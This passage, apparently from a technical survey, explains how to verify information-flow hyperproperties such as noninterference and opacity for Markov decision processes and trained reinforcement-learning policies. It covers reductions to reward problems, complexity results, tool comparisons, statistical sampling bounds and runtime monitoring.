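where $q_i$ is a weight, $s_i$ a starting state, $\sigma_{k_i}$ one of the policies and $T_i$ a set of target states. The symbol $\bowtie$ stands for a comparison such as "at least", "equal to" or "within $\varepsilon$ of". A program can check a "for all policies" requirement by looking for a policy that violates it, but the class does not allow "for all" and "there is" in the same formula.

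The method turns the formula into ordinary reward problems:

1. Group the probabilities that have the same policy and the same start. A policy with memory can remember where it started, so it can behave differently in each group.
2. Extend the state with a record of which targets the run has already reached. Give a reward of $q_i$ when the run first reaches $T_i$. A group's expected reward then equals its weighted sum of probabilities.
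3. Compute the highest and lowest expected reward for each group.
4. Add up the highest values, and add up the lowest. Policies can achieve any total between these two, by deciding at random at the start of a run whether to follow the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring policy.

On the printing machine, noninterference requires $q_0-q_1=0$, where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the probabilities of printing 1 when the secret is 0 and when it is 1. The reward for printing 1 is therefore 1 if the secret is 0 and −1 if the secret is 1. The reverse copier achieves the highest total, 1, and the copier the lowest, −1. Since 0 lies between them, some policy satisfies noninterference. One such policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to decide whether to copy or reverse the secret. It prints 1 half the time for both secrets, so it leaks nothing to an observer who cannot see the coin, even though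 it mixes two policies that each reveal the secret completely.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no reward on single traces can favour the safe policies over the copier. Here the leaking policies have the highest and lowest rewards, and the safe ones lie between them. The method computes both extremes to find what is possible between them, whereas a learner that maximised the same reward would end up with the reverse copier.

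The method is fast unless the formula mentions many different targets, because the record in step 2 can multiply the number of states by up to $2^m$:

| Policies allowed | Requirement | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A fixed number of different targets | polynomial time |
| Any | Targets that a run never leaves | polynomial time |
| Any | A separate policy for each probability | polynomial time |
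| Any | Any number of targets to reach | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time |
| Any | Any number of sets to visit infinitely often | NP-complete |
| Memoryless and deterministic | Two probabilities of reaching a target are equal | NP-complete |

All known methods for solving an NP-complete problem take exponential time in the worst case. Equality is easier to handle when policies can use memory and randomness, because the achievable values then fill an interval. Deterministic, memoryless policies achieve only a finite set of values, so the program must check whether a particular value is among them.

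Gerlach and colleagues also allow several comparisons joined by "and". For reachability, the three polynomial cases stay polynomial, except that the first two become NP-complete if the formula can require probabilities to differ by more than some $\varepsilon>0$. However, an overview table in the paper lists a chain of equalities with one shared target as NP-complete. This appears to be a mistake, since such a chain holds whenever the intervals of achievable values share a point, which is easy to check.

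Thus, if the policies see the whole state, polynomial time is enough to solve the requirement that robots from two secret starting points succeed equally often and with probability at least $\lambda$. The class excludes partial observability and shared actions, which Andriushchenko and colleagues include. It also excludes requirements that compare runs step by step, because these need self-composition.

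In tests on a laptop, the new program handled much larger models than earlier tools. In one task, a robot follows a fixed route across a grid while a janitor may block its way, and its chance of arriving must be almost the same whatever the janitor does. The program took 7 seconds for a 100×100 grid, with about a million states, and under a minute for a 200×200 grid, with eight million. HyperPAYNT, the tool built on the family search, did not finish the 100×100 grid within an hour. The new program did worse on a coin-tossing problem whose model contains many cycles, timing out at about 250,000 states. HyperPAYNT and HyperProb also accept formulas outside this class, so the comparison shows how much a program gains by exploiting the simpler form.

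### Calculating what a trained policy does

Checking one trained policy is easier than reasoning about all policies. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and a program can check HyperPCTL formulas on it even if a neural network chooses the actions. The program only needs the network's action probabilities in each reachable state.

The small wildfire task could be checked this way. HypRL's agents see only their coordinates, so their positions determine the probability of every move. The chain needs at most the 2,592 states counted earlier for positions, fires and victims, plus one for runs that have broken the distance or fire rule. A model checker could compute the exact probability of satisfying the formula within the time limit.

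A network with memory makes the chain larger, because its internal state becomes part of the chain's state and may differ for every history. The StarCraft battles have no table of transition probabilities. In both cases the alternative is to run the policy many times.

### What 3,000 pairs of runs can show

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 independent pairs of runs and none of them violates a "for all, for all" formula. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. It falls to 5% at

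$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx0.000998.$$

The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs.

The pairs have to be independent, so the test takes 6,000 runs. Comparing all of the roughly 18 million possible pairs among those runs would give less evidence than 18 million independent tests. For example, if the only danger is a rare run with an odd output, the test can detect it only if one of the 6,000 runs is odd, however many comparisons the tester makes.

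Many pairs may also satisfy a formula only because its condition does not apply to them. Observational determinism, for example, covers only pairs with the same public input. If 1% of random pairs meet that condition, only about 30 of 3,000 pairs test the property, and the bound on violations among such pairs is about 10%. Fixing the public input and deliberately varying the secret is a better approach. The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, so it does not protect against an attacker who can choose the one input in a million that causes a leak.

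Comparing probabilities takes more data. With 3,000 runs for each secret, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the estimated difference between two output probabilities to about 0.05, at 95% confidence. That is easily accurate enough to detect the noisy copier, but no finite sample can prove that two probabilities are exactly equal, so a sampled test of probabilistic noninterference has to tolerate a small difference between them.

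This approach is called *statistical model checking*. In *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019) sample groups of runs from a Markov chain and use a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To decide whether a probability is above a threshold $p$, the test compares how well $p+\varepsilon$ and $p-\varepsilon$ fit the data so far. The user must assume the true probability does not lie between these two values. The paper extends this assumption to formulas that combine several probabilities, and tests the method on problems such as timing leaks in encryption.

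*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and Bonakdarpour, 2019) calculates the significance level directly from the samples, so there is no need to choose such a margin in advance. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (Das, 2022) uses a Bayesian test instead and reports that it takes less time and fewer samples.

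### Why samples do not settle "there is"

The delivery robot from the earlier example must keep its destination opaque. If a sampled run to $A$ and a sampled run to $B$ look different to the observer, that is no evidence against opacity, because another run to $B$ may look the same as the run to $A$. If the two sampled runs do look the same, that shows only that this particular run to $A$ has a match.

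Drawing more runs to $B$ helps only if the counterpart is reasonably common. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester who draws 3,000 has a 74% chance of missing it and getting the same result as if no counterpart existed. With a known model, a program can search for the counterpart directly, however improbable it is.

For sampling, a more suitable requirement is that most runs to $A$ have a reasonably likely counterpart. HyperPCTL\*, the logic that Wang, Nalluri and colleagues introduced, can express this with one probability inside another:

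$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_1}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi_2}(\pi_1\text{ and }\pi_2\text{ match})>p_1\big)>p_2.$$

If $p_1$ is 1%, a tester needs 299 draws of $\pi_2$ for each $\pi_1$ to have a 95% chance of seeing a counterpart that occurs with that frequency. Each inner test can be wrong, so the outer test has to allow for their errors, as Das's method does. The stricter requirement is also closer to what is needed for privacy, since a counterpart that occurs once in 10,000 runs hardly misleads an observer who knows the policy.

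Sampling works better if a second policy supplies the witness. In the wildfire task, the medic's policy produces a run for each run of the firefighter, so each episode either succeeds or fails. After 3,000 successful episodes, the tester can bound the failure probability of this pair of policies at 0.1%. A failed episode shows that the medic chose badly, but a suitable run may still have existed.

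### Watching a policy in use

A monitor on a deployed policy has the same strengths and limits. For observational determinism, it can store the outputs of past runs and compare each new run with those that had the same public input. It can raise an alarm as soon as two outputs differ, but its memory has to grow with the number of different inputs. For generalised noninterference, it can never establish a violation with certainty. The kind of shield used for collision avoidance does not help here because it checks each move only against the current episode.

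Correcting the outputs is harder than detecting a difference. Suppose a monitor forces the copier to repeat whatever it printed in its first run. All outputs then agree, so the monitor never detects a violation. But the first output was a copy of the first secret, and every later run reveals that secret again. To prevent this, the designer has to choose the permitted output before the copier receives any secret.
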